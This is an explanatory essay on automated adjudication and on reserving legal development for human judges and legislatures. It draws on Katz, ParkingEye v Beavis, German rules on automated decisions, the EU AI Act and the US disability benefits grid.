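# Reserving changes in the law for human judges and legislatures when machines decide routine cases

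## How law changes through cases, and what would be reserved for humans

In automated adjudication, a computer system rather than a human makes the first decision on a legal claim. It is usually proposed for routine disputes, such as small debts, traffic fines, welfare claims, and contract cases that depend on a few documents. When human judges settle such disputes, some of their decisions also change what the law requires of everyone afterward. Some proposals would let machines decide the routine cases but reserve changes in the law for human judges and legislatures.

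Some proposals limit the kinds of case a machine may decide, or have it flag unusual cases and hand them to a person. Others send legal questions to a higher court, staff the appeal courts only with humans, leave interpretation to the legislature, or set an end date for every rule a machine applies. All of them assume some account of how law changes when people decide every case.

### One line of cases

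A court of first instance is the first to decide a dispute. It hears the evidence, finds the facts and applies the law. The loser can usually appeal to a higher court to correct the decision. Appeal courts mostly accept the facts already found and consider questions of law. The highest court for a body of law is called the apex court. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a higher court's decision is also a precedent, which lower courts must follow when the same point comes up again and to which the court that made it gives weight.

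American cases about eavesdropping show what courts can do with a precedent. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had tapped a Seattle bootlegger's telephone lines, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not a search because the agents had not physically entered his property. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), agents had held a listening device against an office wall from the room next door. The Court followed *Olmstead* and allowed the evidence. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), police had pushed a microphone on a spike through a wall until it touched a heating duct. The Court threw out the convictions because the spike had physically entered the premises, but it did not overrule the earlier cases. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent, which means declining to apply it because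 the new facts differ in a way that matters.

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a telephone booth from which Charles Katz passed on betting information. The trial court admitted the recordings, and the federal appeals court agreed because nobody had entered the booth. Both courts applied the law as it stood. The Supreme Court reversed them and overruled its own precedent, declaring the physical-entry rule no longer binding. Courts later adopted a test from one justice's separate opinion, which asks whether the person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy".

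### Applying law and developing it

In *Katz*, the lower courts applied settled law and the Supreme Court developed it. Legal development means a change in what the law requires, through new rulings, exceptions, overruling or legislation. Applying the law and developing it overlap, which complicates giving the first job to machines and the second to humans.

The phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy" settles very little by itself. Someone has to decide whether a person has one in a hired car or in a rubbish bag left on the kerb, and each decision adds to what the phrase means. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh concedes in a footnote that some applications of seemingly settled law develop it by setting benchmarks for how courts should apply a standard. He cites *Ornelas v. United States* (1996), in which the Supreme Court told appeal courts to review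 findings of "probable cause" afresh, partly because such rules acquire content only as courts apply them.

Standards in private law, such as "reasonable care" or "reasonable time", work the same way. Suppose a system decides 10,000 late-delivery claims a year and treats 14 days as a reasonable time in every one. Traders who notice the pattern will plan around a 14-day limit, even though no court or legislature has set one.

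Rules with numbers in them are not much safer to automate, because they still leave choices to the programmers. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) reports an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. For the same driving, groups that coded the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, while those that coded its intent issued 1.5. The programmers had to choose how much sensor error to allow and whether to count a cluster of violations as one, neither of which the speed limit specified. Even among the groups that coded the letter of the law, the standard deviation was about 453 tickets, so teams with identical instructions could differ by hundreds of tickets.

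Courts already roughly separate routine cases from those that change the law. Many of them, as Volokh notes, mark an opinion "unpublished" when they think it merely applies settled law, and such opinions do not bind later courts. But Crootof cites research on how these decisions still act as precedent and can magnify mistakes over time. She also observes, more generally, that a series of small changes in interpretation can shift the law a long way even if no single case would merit a place in a textbook. This is a problem for any plan to reserve important cases for humans, because none of these cases would have seemed important enough to reserve.

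### Four steps of legal change

For law to change through cases, four things have to happen:

1. Someone notices a new question, or notices that an old answer no longer works.
2. The question reaches someone with authority to answer it.
3. That person or body answers it on adequate information.
4. Later decisions apply the answer.

In *Katz*, the defence objected to the recordings even though precedent was against it. After losing at trial and on appeal, it took the objection to the Supreme Court, the only court that could overrule the precedent. By then the Court had nearly forty years of experience with the physical-entry rule, including two cases that came out differently because a device had gone through a wall in only one of them. Trial judges around the country then had to apply the test that replaced the rule.

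If any one step fails, the process stops. A country could keep excellent human judges on its highest court but never send them a case worth deciding, or the court could rule well while the software keeps applying the old rule.

### Why software might freeze the law

Crootof writes about systems in which humans and software share the judging, with the software either advising a judge or deciding low-level cases that can be appealed to a human. She thinks these systems will favour stability at the expense of change, an effect she calls technological–legal lock-in. She adds that her concerns apply at least as strongly where no human takes part. She expects two separate mechanisms to cause lock-in.

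Automating a rule can make it harder to change. Someone has to write the rule into code or train a model on past decisions, and institutions then adapt to the result. A later change has to overcome their inertia and the lobbying of any group that profits from the current version. People are also less likely to notice that someone decided what a program lets them do, whereas they know that a legislature passed a statute and could repeal it. Training on old decisions also carries old values forward. Crootof's example is an Amazon recruitment program that learned to mark down women because of whom the company had favoured in the past. Human judging changes without anyone planning it, as judges live through events, grow older and retire, but software changes only when someone orders an update and pays for it.

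The other mechanism concerns the human supervisor, and it is more troubling for anyone deciding what to reserve for humans. Suppose a machine handles ordinary cases and a judge steps in only for outliers. Social attitudes shift, and a result that used to look fair begins to look unfair in thousands of ordinary cases at once. The judge will not correct the error, because none of these cases is an outlier. Crootof suspects that judges may also come to accept the program's limits as natural, or lose the skill and inclination to overrule it.

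*Katz* is a good test of this argument. The microphone was on the outside of a phone booth, with no physical entry, so the case looked very much like *Goldman*, where the device was placed against a wall. A system that looked for unusual facts would probably have classed *Katz* as routine and decided it correctly under the old rule. But lawyers and judges had changed their view of that rule.

Crootof offers mechanisms and examples but does not measure a court before and after automation, so the size of the effect is unknown. The article also describes AI as brittle pattern-matching that cannot step outside its instructions, a dated description that fits poorly with systems that now draft reasoned awards. Neither mechanism depends on that description, though, because even a very capable model will go on applying a rule if nobody has authorised it to depart from it, as the trial judge in *Katz*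 did.

She also accepts that lock-in can be useful, because a society may want certain rules to be hard to change, and constitutions serve that purpose. She objects to who would choose those rules. Often it would be a firm with a product to sell, and at best it would be the legislature then in office, which would bind its successors.

### Judging the machine by its opinions

Volokh would judge a machine by what it produces rather than how it reasons. In his "Modified John Henry Test", named after the legendary railway worker who raced a steam drill, a program and perhaps ten average performers in some field carry out the same ten tasks. A panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the machine's, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. The standard depends on the job, so a program meant for a supreme court has to match experienced appellate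 judges, while one meant for a local trial court has to match someone less distinguished.

Volokh would evaluate an AI judge by whether the opinions it writes are persuasive. He argues that a program able to write winning briefs is already close to being able to serve as a judge. It can write the best argument for each possible result, compare them, and choose the most persuasive. If experts find that argument persuasive, they have in effect concluded that the result is right. He wants the program to explain its decisions in opinions and to be strongly protected against hacking. He does not think it matters whether the program feels compassion or understands liberty if readers prefer its opinions.

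Volokh extends this argument to developing the law. Most appellate cases, he argues, raise technical questions of interpretation or call for modest changes, and in the figures he used, about half of the US Supreme Court's opinions were unanimous. For the few disputes that depend on a society's deepest values, he would accept an all-human council with power to review the machine's decisions. He would therefore also reserve some decisions for humans, but he selects them by how controversial they are, which would leave out most of the common errors Crootof describes.

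Volokh's main concession is that machines may be unable, at first or indefinitely, to predict how a legal rule will work. A court choosing a rule has to predict whether later courts will struggle to apply it, how people will respond, and which social norms it will strengthen. If machines can't do this, he grants, there might never be machine judges who develop law. But he adds that humans also predict badly, and a machine only has to match them. He recognises that this reply weakens his test, because evaluators with poor foresight cannot reliably tell a sound prediction from a merely plausible one. He keeps the test as the best measure available.

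The concession was a "perhaps" in 2019 about programs that did not yet exist, so it is not evidence of what current models can predict. The weakness in the test will last longer, because a panel reads an opinion on one day, while the effects of a rule emerge over years in cases the panel never sees. *Olmstead* persuaded five of the nine justices, and the Court abandoned its rule 39 years later. An opinion's persuasiveness is relevant to the third step of legal change, the quality of the answer, but it is little guide to whether anyone will notice when the answer stops working. Volokh proposes to address that by replacing AI judges every three years and running the contest again.

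A more recent objection, from Cox (2026), is that building a machine usually means fixing its objectives in advance, which can prevent it from weighing uncertainty about which values are right. A court that is considering overruling itself often has this uncertainty. However, Cox denies that human judges should be preferred because they explain their decisions, since they do not give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines. It is unclear how far the point about fixed objectives applies to language models, which can describe competing values at length.

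### Dividing the work

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) consider dividing judicial work between humans and machines. They contrast "equitable justice", which relies on a judge's discretion and moral judgment in the individual case, with "codified justice", which favours standard procedures. Codified justice is older than AI. Their examples, as cited by a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, include federal sentencing guidelines and tables for disability benefits. AI makes codified justice cheap, and they expect this to change what people want from courts.

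The division of labour they describe comes in two forms. Humans and machines may share one stage of a case, for example when a program produces a risk score and a judge decides what to do with it. Or they may handle separate stages or subjects, for example when machines find certain facts and a judge applies the law to them, or when a rule keeps automated judging out of criminal cases. They also raise the possibility that even appeal courts could be split, with humans making rules and machines applying them. The Jotwell review gives a working example from professional football, where video evidence generally settles whether a team has scored but only advises the referee on penalties and sendings-off.

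Re and Solow-Niederman see promise in this division of work but also have doubts. Nobody knows the right split beforehand, and finding it means experimenting on people with real cases. A bad split could combine the expense and inconsistency of humans with the rigidity of machines, and commercial pressure may set the terms before any legislature has considered them. Their main doubt is whether the arrangement would last. As people get used to fast, uniform decisions, they start to see human discretion as wasteful, and support for the human share declines. Re and Solow-Niederman place more hope in governments that shape the market for judicial software. It is also hard to separate making rules from applying them because, as the speed-limit programmers found, much rule-making happens during application.

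### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Most systems called "robot judges" produce a summary, a score or a draft to assist a person, who then decides the case. Automated adjudication includes only systems that issue the outcome themselves, with a person involved afterwards, if at all.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has committed to using AI to support judicial decision-making, not to replace it, in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026. The statement bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026). Pilots so far have covered lower-risk work such as summaries, transcription, redaction and chronologies.

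The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, has an "AI arbitrator" that drafts awards in construction disputes between two parties who argue on documents alone. The association says a human arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and issues the award. The law firm Troutman, in *The AI Arbitrator*, describes the system as an opt-in, supervised workflow and "not a robot judge". Another firm, Quinn Emanuel, in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), reported that the system had not issued an award as of March 2026, but expected it to expand to other kinds of case later in the year.

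A human signature on a decision does not prove that a human made it. Crootof warned that judges will tend to follow a program's recommendation if departing from it draws more criticism. In Canada, a decision has already set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI. The Law360 article *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone would detect it when the text contains no obvious fabrications.

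China has taken automation further into the ordinary work of its courts. Ferrari (2026) describes national and local "smart court" projects in which software finds similar past cases, drafts judgments and, in certain contexts, offers the public automated options. The first two uses are nominally assistance, but the automated options may go beyond that.

Estonia, the most famous example, has a semi-automated procedure for civil claims of up to €8,000. According to the Blavatnik School of Government (2026), at Oxford, a computer generates orders from the information that the parties supply and issues them automatically. Of the systems described here, this one comes nearest to deciding cases. Estonia's fame, however, rests on an incorrect report. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that an Estonian team was designing an AI judge for claims of up to €7,000, and Crootof's article opens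 with the story. The Estonian Ministry of Justice, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), called the report misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project or even the ambition.

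## Sorting cases by subject, value and discretion

Estonia's €8,000 ceiling illustrates the simplest design for reserving some cases for human judges. A legislature decides in advance which cases a machine may take, based on the subject of the claim, the amount at stake, or whether the law gives the decision-maker discretion. The design is inexpensive, and everyone knows before a claim starts who will decide it. The program also doesn't have to assess whether it can handle a case. But the legislature has to know, before any case is argued, that cases of that type will raise no new question of law.

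English civil courts already sort claims partly by value, and most claims up to £10,000 go to a simplified small claims track. But a judge makes the allocation, and under the procedural rules must also consider the complexity of the law and the claim's importance to people outside the case. Disputes over allocation add to legal costs. The Court of Appeal (2025) heard an appeal solely about which track suited an intellectual property claim, and Lord Justice Arnold thought it obviously undesirable to spend more money on that question. A fixed threshold would end such disputes because a judge would no longer choose the track.

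### German rules on automated decisions

Germany has unusually detailed rules about what government agencies may let a machine decide alone. The rules do not apply to courts. The constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, and anyone who disputes an automated decision can eventually take it to a judge.

The general rule is in Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017. According to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an agency may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to order the owner of an illegally built shed to demolish it. A margin of assessment is latitude in deciding whether a condition is met, and courts review that decision only lightly. The usual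 example is marking an exam.

Full automation needs separate permission in each field, such as the fee that German households pay for public broadcasting. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters send out fee notices fully automatically, but only where they have no discretion or margin of assessment.

Section 35a bars machines from decisions that involve a choice by the agency, but not from decisions that require interpreting the law. German courts treat most vague statutory terms as having one correct meaning, which they determine without deferring to the agency. These terms therefore leave the agency no margin, and a program may apply them. For example, people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "dwelling" for the broadcasting fee, but a program could still apply the broadcaster's answer to every household. Another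 section of the Act requires agencies that use automation to consider significant facts that the automated procedure would miss, but this duty does not extend to new legal arguments.

Tax law goes further. Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, credits the tax authorities with driving the 2016 reform that produced section 35a and parallel rules for tax and social benefits. In its bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 18/7457*), the government argued for the reform partly on grounds of necessity, warning that without new rules the tax offices might soon be unable to do their job as the constitution requires.

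Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, reproduced in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, lets tax offices assess, correct or cancel a tax bill by automation alone unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. It does not exclude discretionary decisions. Tax offices may also automate the conditions they attach to an assessment, such as a time limit, if the federal finance ministry or the highest state tax authorities have ordered this in general instructions. In effect, senior officials exercise the discretion once for everybody, and the software applies their choice.

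A tax return can reach a human official in several ways. Risk-management software picks out suspicious returns for an official to examine. Section 88(5) of the Code also requires tax offices to pass a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns to officials, and to let officials select any others they want to see. Section 150(7) requires the form to include a free-text field where taxpayers can enter anything they think needs an official, and filling it in counts as a reason for human handling.

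For legal development, the free-text field is the most promising of these routes to human review, because it lets taxpayers, who have the most reason to object, do part of the sorting. The official form invites them to use it when they have deliberately taken a legal view that differs from the tax administration's. Someone with a new argument can therefore put it to a human without waiting for an appeal.

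But taxpayers first have to know that there is an argument to make. Without some prompt, the tax office need not check whether a different legal view of the declared facts is possible. In evidence to the Bundestag in 2016, the tax judge Jürgen Brandt cited decisions going back to the 1950s on this point. If the taxpayer says nothing and the software finds nothing suspicious, the old interpretation stands.

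### European and French limits

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore allows a country to authorise automated judging by passing a statute with such safeguards.

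A token human signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a "decision" if a lender drew strongly on it when refusing a loan. But Article 22 concerns how a person's own case is handled, whether or not the case raises a new legal question. A human reviewer would therefore satisfy it by applying the existing rule without considering whether the rule should change.

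The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. Its "high-risk" uses include helping courts to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts, as well as similar uses in out-of-court dispute resolution. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data and make human oversight possible. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, which does not bind by itself, adds that final decision-making must remain human-driven. Purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk.

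These duties were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the whole Act to be in effect. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks they have mainly given the EU more time.

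France has limited machine judging since 1978. Its data protection law forbids a court to base a decision that assesses someone's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. This rule targets profiling, so it would not by itself stop a program that compares two times on a parking record and orders payment. The same law restricts fully automated decisions more generally, but exempts many administrative ones.

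When France's Constitutional Council reviewed that exception in 2018, it held that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This limit comes closer than any of the other provisions to reserving changes in the law for humans, but it does nothing to alert the agency when a rule needs changing.

### The debate over easy cases

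Sorting cases in advance relies on an old idea in legal philosophy that most cases are easy and a minority are hard, but it is difficult to tell which are which. Tim Wu's *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019) treats hard cases as a normal challenge for courts and one reason to expect hybrid systems of humans and software.

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account in a 1958 article, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. In his example, a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. An ordinary car falls within the "core" of the word's settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in a "penumbra", where the meaning is unsettled and a judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover. This distinction seems to provide a sorting rule, under which machines would decide core cases and judges would decide those in the penumbra.

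The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but nobody can tell whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for.

Fuller's other example is even harder for a machine. A rule makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the rule applies to the passenger but not to the other man. Fuller concluded that people consult a rule's purpose even in core cases, but do not notice because the purpose is so obvious.

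Frederick Schauer, an American scholar of legal rules, argued in *Easy Cases* (1985) that easy cases are everywhere, and that lawyers overlook them because hardly anyone takes them to court. He also recognised that a case can be hard even when the wording is clear. Two clear rules may conflict, or a literal reading may defeat a rule's purpose or produce a result that people at the time find unacceptable. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), he added that legal systems differ in how far they let judges depart from clear words to avoid a foolish result, and that a society might sensibly accept a few foolish results in return for predictability.

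This is a respectable defence of machine judging. A legislature could knowingly accept that the system will sometimes fine a dozing passenger, if it makes justice much cheaper for everyone else. But the defence is weaker when the concern is legal development, because a case is easy only given the arguments and attitudes of the time. *Katz* was easy for the two lower courts, which had a precedent on almost identical facts. A case may look easy only because nobody has yet made the argument against the settled answer, and a sorting rule fixed in advance will send it to the machine with the other easy cases.

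### *ParkingEye v Beavis*

On 15 April 2013, Barry Beavis parked at a retail park in Chelmsford, England. Parking was free for two hours, and about 20 signs warned of an £85 charge for staying longer. Beavis stayed for nearly three hours. He ignored the demands for payment, and ParkingEye, the company that managed the car park, sued.

His main defence was that the charge was a penalty. English courts will not enforce a contract term that punishes someone for breaking the contract. In the leading authority, *Dunlop* (1915), Lord Dunedin distinguished a genuine advance estimate of the loss, which courts enforce, from a sum meant to frighten the other side into performing, which they do not. The Court of Appeal's *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015) recounts how judges loosened this test in later commercial cases. In 1996, for example, a judge allowed a bank to charge an extra 1% interest after a default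 because it had a good commercial reason.

ParkingEye had lost nothing when Beavis overstayed, since the space would otherwise have stood empty or held another car parked for free. On a literal reading of Lord Dunedin's test, the £85 charge looked like a penalty, but county courts were usually enforcing such charges. ParkingEye (2013) claimed to have won over 90% of its hearings and said that template defences from internet forums had persuaded no judge that its charges were penalties. The company was not a neutral source, and The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, mentioned a county court judge who had ruled against its charges, though that ruling bound no other court.

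So a program that encoded the 1915 test would probably have rejected the claim, while one trained on recent county court outcomes would probably have allowed it. Both designs are plausible, and neither would have been likely to flag the case as difficult.

All three of the usual sorting rules would have sent it to a machine:

- By value, £85 is far below any ceiling that a legislature is likely to set.
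- By subject, a parking charge is among the first things anyone would put on a list of routine disputes.
- By discretion, the court had no choice to make about the remedy. The charge was either enforceable or it was not, and deciding which was a matter of interpretation, of the kind that section 35a leaves open to automation.

A free-text field would have done better, because Beavis could have written down his legal objection. But everyone else who had copied a defence from an internet forum could have used the field too, and someone would still have had to recognise that this familiar argument deserved an authoritative answer.

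A district judge would normally have heard the claim under the small claims procedure. According to the Court of Appeal, however, people in the court system recognised that this case and a similar one raised points of principle likely to affect many other claims, so both went to Judge Moloney, the senior civil judge for the region. Parking Prankster (2014), in *Cambridge Report*, a blog by a campaigner against parking charges, says courts around the country had paused large numbers of cases to await the result. At the hearing, Moloney observed that the recent cases on commercial justification all concerned large companies with lawyers on both sides, and none involved a consumer.

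Moloney found for ParkingEye but gave Beavis permission to appeal, and sent the appeal straight to the Court of Appeal. *Arguments to use if ParkingEye try and use HHJ Moloney's judgment* (Parking Prankster, 2014) reports his reasons. The authorities seemed to conflict, and the point mattered for the development of the law. People without lawyers were also raising the same points in numerous pending small claims, and busy district judges were asking for clear guidance.

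This suggests that the usual sorting rules are based on the wrong features. They assess each claim separately, but much of this one's importance came from the many similar claims. A statistical flag for unusual cases would not obviously have helped either, because the facts were very ordinary. A system that counted how often defendants raised the same legal objection, and how often judges disagreed about it, might have found the problem, but it would have needed human judges to hear those cases.

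The Court of Appeal ruled for ParkingEye, and so did the Supreme Court, by six to one. The Supreme Court heard the appeal together with *Cavendish v El Makdessi*, a dispute over the sale of an advertising group. *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Limited v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court's press summary, quotes the judges calling the penalty rule an "ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice which has not weathered well". They kept the rule but replaced the usual test. A term is now a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the innocent party in having the contract performed. ParkingEye had a legitimate interest in running the scheme, the landowner had one in keeping spaces free for shoppers, and £85 was not excessive for those purposes.

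### How often small claims change the law

There is a good case against keeping human judges on every parking claim for the sake of a case like *Beavis*, which comes once in a generation. The restatement was the top court's first review of penalties since *Dunlop*, a century earlier, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Supreme Court hands down judgment in ParkingEye Limited v Beavis* (2015). The case also took a lot of free work by Beavis's barristers in the Supreme Court. Buchan (2018), in *The perils of parking*, notes that consumer disputes are rarely argued even in the lower courts, because the sums are small and the loser of an appeal may have to pay the other side's costs.

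Nobody seems to have counted how many small claims lead to a change in the law, but caseloads put an upper limit on the share that do so in the Supreme Court. The county courts of England and Wales receive more than a million claims a year, and the Supreme Court decides fewer than a hundred cases. Even if all of those cases had begun in the county courts, fewer than one claim in 10,000 would get there, and the true rate for small claims must be far lower.

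*Beavis* is also a weaker example than it first appears, because the law on penalties might well have changed without it. The joined case was worth about $44 million, according to the *Summary of Supreme Court Judgment* (2015) by Gough Square Chambers, whose barristers acted for ParkingEye. A sorting rule based on value would have left that case with human judges, who could have announced the same test.

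But they would have done so with less to work on. The lead judgment treated the disputed terms in *Cavendish* as part of the price of the business, and therefore outside the penalty rule. Only the parking charge required the judges to apply their new test to a term that the rule covered. The parking case also changed consumer law, which could not have come up in a dispute between wealthy business partners. Under the regulations on unfair terms, the question had been whether a consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. Gatehouse Chambers' *Unfair terms after ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* argues that the majority in effect asked whether the term itself was reasonable. Lord Toulson dissented on this part of the case because he did not think the company had shown that a motorist would have agreed.

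Few small claims become leading cases, but a great many raised the question that Beavis took to the Supreme Court. The Parking Prankster put ParkingEye's filings at up to 2,000 claims a week, or around 100,000 a year at that pace. If officials had checked a random 1% of them, as German tax offices check some returns, they would have seen about 1,000 files a year, many with the same objection. They would easily have found an example, but they would also have needed the knowledge to see that the objection might be right and the authority to send it to someone who could decide.

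A count of Supreme Court cases also misses changes in the law made by lower courts. Buchan argues that lower-court decisions after *Beavis* seem to have widened the rights of parking companies significantly. The process continues in *Vehicle Control Services Ltd v Moroslaw Ozog* (2026), a county court appeal over £100 charges in which the parties disputed whether the driver had made a contract at all. The parking company complained that the district judge had given too little weight to a series of decisions by more senior county court judges upholding similar signs. Those decisions did not bind the district judge, but the company relied on them much as it would have relied on precedent.

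## The US disability grid, a system of mass decision by fixed rules

Since 1978, the US Social Security Administration has used published tables in deciding claims for disability benefits. The tables are officially the "medical-vocational guidelines" and are usually called the grid. Officials establish a few facts about each claimant, and if those facts match a row in a table, that row determines the result. A claimant who matches no row gets an individual judgment. The method of decision therefore depends on the facts of the case, whereas sorting by subject or value picks the decision-maker before anyone has looked at the case.

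The grid has applied fixed rules to a very large caseload for more than four decades, with exceptions for people the rules don't fit. Humans handle every claim, so it is not automated adjudication, but it has operated long enough to show how the law developed in both the tables and the exceptions.

### The five steps

US law counts adults as disabled if a medical condition prevents them from doing any substantial paid work and has lasted, or should last, at least a year, or should end in death. State agencies make the first decision on the federal agency's behalf. They work through five questions in order, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) sets out in *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations*:

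1. Does the claimant earn more than a set amount, which was $1,620 a month for most people in 2025? If so, the claim fails.
2. Is the condition severe, and will it last long enough? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does the condition match, or equal in severity, an entry in the agency's list of disabling impairments? If so, the claim succeeds on medical grounds alone.
4. Can the claimant still do a job they held in the past five years? If so, the claim fails.
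5. Could the claimant adjust to any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy? If so, the claim fails. Otherwise it succeeds.

Before step 4, an official assesses the claimant's "residual functional capacity", the most the person can still do through a normal working week. The assessment includes a strength grade. Someone who can do "light" work can lift 20 pounds occasionally and 10 pounds frequently. "Sedentary" work means mostly sitting and lifting no more than 10 pounds.

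The grid applies only at step 5. By then the burden of proof has moved from the claimant to the agency, as a federal appeals court explained in *Sherwin v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (1982), an early case on the grid. The agency must show that suitable jobs exist, but not that any are vacant, nearby or open to the claimant. Among 2022 applications to the insurance programme for workers, 47% of approvals and about 36% of denials came at step 5.

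### Two claimants a year apart

The grid has separate tables for people limited to sedentary, light and medium work. Each row combines an age band, a level of education and a type of past work, and ends with "disabled" or "not disabled".

Suppose two people, aged 54 and 55, both left school after ninth grade and have done only unskilled jobs. Both can now do light work but not their old jobs, and neither has any other limitation. Under the tables in the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*, the 55-year-old counts as disabled and the 54-year-old does not. If both could do only sedentary work, the cutoff would be 50 instead of 55.

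| Strength | Age | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 54 | 202.10 | Not disabled |
| Light | 55 | 202.01 | Disabled |
| Sedentary | 49 | 201.18 | Not disabled |
| Sedentary | 50 | 201.09 | Disabled |

The age bands reflect an assumption that people gradually find it harder to adapt to new work as they get older. Moving into an older band on a birthday can decide a claim, but under the regulations, judges must not apply the bands mechanically to someone close to a boundary.

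### *Heckler v. Campbell*

Before the grid, the agency relied on vocational experts, who testified at hearings about what jobs a claimant could do. Critics complained that the experts treated similar people differently. The grid replaced much of this testimony with a single set of answers, and the Supreme Court upheld its use in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983).

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for disability benefits in 1979 because of a bad back and high blood pressure. After the agency turned her down, she had a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the agency. The judge found that she could no longer work as a maid but could do light work. She was 52, with a limited education and a history of unskilled jobs. The grid classed people like her as able to find other work, so the judge denied her claim.

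The agency's Appeals Council and a federal trial court upheld the decision, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, reversed it. That court had long required the agency to name specific jobs and describe what they involved, reasoning that a claimant otherwise had no real chance to show that she couldn't do them. The grid didn't list specific jobs. Seven other federal appeals courts had accepted the agency's use of the grid.

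All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the grid was valid. Justice Powell's opinion divided step 5 into two questions. The agency must use evidence from a hearing to decide what a particular claimant can do, because that is a fact about the person. But it may settle once, by regulation, what jobs exist in the national economy, because the answer is the same for every claimant and arguing about it at every hearing would waste an overburdened agency's time. The Second Circuit's decision appeared to rest on a principle that an agency must let people respond when it treats a fact as already known. The Supreme Court held that this principle did not apply, because the rulemaking process had already tested the facts and Campbell had not challenged that process.

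The Court relied on several safeguards. Claimants could present evidence about their own abilities and argue that the grid did not describe them. A judge could apply a row only if it described the claimant accurately, and had to consider any limitations that the grid left out.

Campbell's own hearing gives reason to doubt these safeguards. She had no lawyer and limited English. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work", but another had said she could lift no more than 10 pounds. The judge rejected the second report without asking her how much she could lift. When she volunteered that a doctor had warned her not to lift weights, the judge remarked that she had stood up several times during the hearing. Yet the case depended on how much she could lift, because at 52, with her education and work history, she would have qualified as disabled under the grid if the judge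 had found that she could do only sedentary work.

Justice Brennan joined the majority but criticised the judge for neglecting a duty to inquire. Justice Marshall would have sent the case back. By then Campbell had applied again, and the agency had found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that the first judge had never explored. Brennan observed that the evidence at the two hearings was apparently similar, though the later finding does not prove that she was disabled in 1979. The table had worked as designed, but the first judge had put her in the wrong row, or at least had not checked that the row was right.

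### When the grid stops deciding

A row decides a claim only if every finding about the claimant matches it. Many claimants fall between two levels of strength. Others have limitations that have little to do with strength, such as depression, poor eyesight or an inability to tolerate dust. For these people the grid is only a "framework". If someone has both kinds of limitation, the official first checks whether lack of strength alone is enough to find them disabled. If it isn't, the official starts from the matching row and estimates how many of the jobs it is based on are ruled out by the other limitations.

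The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to the Social Security Administration's own policies, the grid serves as a framework more often than it directs a result. State agencies can generally deny a framework claim by citing three occupations that the person could still do. When such a claim reaches a hearing, a vocational expert usually testifies.

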